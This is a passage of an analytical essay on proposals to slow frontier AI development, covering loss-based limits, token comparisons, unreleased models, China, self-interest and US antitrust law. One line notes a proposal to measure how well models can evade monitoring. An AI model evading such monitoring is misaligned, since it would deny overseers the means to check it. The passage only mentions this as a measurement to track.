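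There may not be much time to do so. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then. At the faster rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks. The acceleration could be partly an artefact of the measurements, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a small amount of text.

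Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures and wanted to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists them. First, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it learns from rewards. Second, companies can shift their figures by changing how they train or test a model. Third, if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

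Some of OpenAI's older models illustrate the first drawback. The capability index in the table combines results from many tests, and a higher number is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 looks the most advanced of the four if judged by loss alone, but o1 and o3 were more capable. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3.

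Losses are also difficult to compare between companies. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. The first model's loss per token is 0.90, while the second's is 0.69, which would be inside Pachocki's range. The two companies also test their models on different text, each taken from its own code. For now, outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss is falling, but they can't tell which company is closer to a given limit.

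Companies could solve the token problem by measuring loss per word on a shared text. Choosing what to measure is harder. Anthropic wants to track several things, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for "other measurements", so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. But using several measures creates more ways to disagree about whether a company has exceeded the limit, and by 5 December the two companies had not agreed on what the limit should be.

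### Progress that rivals can't see

Anthropic's charts also revealed three unreleased models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), they date from August, September and November, and the newest is considerably more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Rivals therefore learned about the August model's results roughly four months late.

Delays like this make pacing harder because, as Fudenberg and Koh found, a firm gains more from racing in secret the longer its rival takes to notice. Anthropic shortened the delay by publishing these results. But it chose what to publish and when, so its rivals can't rely on hearing about the next model as soon. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had suggested publishing three other figures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee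 AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Regular reports on computing power might warn rivals of a large training run before it produced a model.

### China

Even if American companies trusted each other completely, they still wouldn't know what Chinese developers will do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who argued on 12 September that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had accepted part of this argument in his essay. He thought companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would overtake them.

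If American companies are a year ahead of Chinese ones, they can use some of that year for safety without any promise from China, but they can't slow down indefinitely. They also have to agree on how long the lead is. A company that thinks it is three months may regard a six-month slowdown as reckless, even if it trusts every American rival.

Amodei replied that the United States could protect its lead with export controls and could seek agreements with China, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He thought that a limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to negotiate but might still be possible, since both countries could slow down without giving up much strategic advantage. By November the two governments had taken one small step, a hotline for reporting incidents. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier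 Essay* that the American lead was large enough for reasonable precautions. Altman said more strongly that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

### Suspicion of self-interest

Sacks also doubted the companies' motives. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, their appeals would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same accusation against Amodei.

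In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, the industry should not regulate itself.

A leading company may want rules that preserve its lead, and competitors who suspect this will be slower to accept its proposals. But self-interest doesn't make a promise to slow down less believable. In a stag hunt, each hunter can rely on the other because hunting stag together is in the other's interest. Competitors have more reason to worry that the rules would bind them more tightly than Anthropic, or that Anthropic would decide whether competitors had broken the rules. Independent evaluators and public limits would help with both worries, which is a good reason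 to take Karpf's point about self-regulation seriously.

Sacks's challenge was fair, and Anthropic's delay partly met it. A six-week delay is better evidence of a company's intentions than an essay alone, because a company that meant to race would be less willing to lose the time. It is hard to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed, though. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may simply have thought the company would be safer, but a delay that raises the share price is a weaker sign of sacrifice.

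### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law makes it risky for companies to work out the details together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. An article in Lawfare explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. Courts can treat agreements between competitors to limit output this way, and a joint pause might look like such an agreement. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to dangerous structures.

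Parallel conduct, in which companies act alike without agreeing to, is legal on its own. For example, OpenAI might see Anthropic slow down and independently decide to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that people who sue under Section 1 must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that alleging parallel conduct is not enough.

However, an agreement need not be written or spoken. Courts can infer one from circumstantial evidence, such as private contacts between the companies or actions that would have been against each company's interests unless the others did the same. Slowing down in a stag hunt is an action of this second kind. Courts treat evidence from such actions cautiously when a market has only a few companies, since each will naturally consider how its rivals will react.

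*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows how close common knowledge can come to an agreement. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each letter listed all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others were considering the same request. The distributors mostly complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had agreed with each other. The Court held that it was enough that they knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

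On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers can point to a public invitation and three quick endorsements. But the film distributors had received specific terms and acted on them, whereas the AI leaders named no speed, limit or date. That vagueness left the companies unsure of each other, and it also gives them a good defence against the claim that they had agreed.

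The same reasoning makes a more useful pledge legally riskier. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If competitors settled those questions among themselves, their pledge would be much more like an agreement to limit output. This may be why Kaplan described Pachocki's common limits as ones each company could adopt individually.

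Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. Both had a point, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its results or delay a model on its own, but fear of antitrust scrutiny is a real obstacle to joint work, as another article in Lawfare argues. A shared limit on capabilities would carry the greatest antitrust risk.

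In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which discussions the government was unlikely to challenge, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one from September. A law requiring every company to wait 60 days could avoid the problem altogether, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. Competitors may also lobby jointly for such a law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not apply to such lobbying. The July letter therefore carried much less legal risk than a private pact would have.

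### What companies had done by early December

Anthropic had changed its conduct the most. It had postponed a training run, moved staff to safety work, adopted the 14-day wait and begun working with embedded evaluators. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. By 5 December, no rival had publicly announced a similar delay. OpenAI had published information it would once have kept secret, and Anthropic had followed within two weeks. This was the clearest case of one company responding to another's example, though it concerned openness rather than speed.

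Development was still moving quickly. Anthropic's delay did not affect the models it had already trained, including the powerful one from November, and OpenAI's figures showed no slowdown. A rival could now reasonably expect Anthropic to accept a short delay for safety. But it still couldn't know whether Anthropic would accept a longer one if nobody else slowed down, or whether OpenAI, Google or SpaceX would accept any delay.
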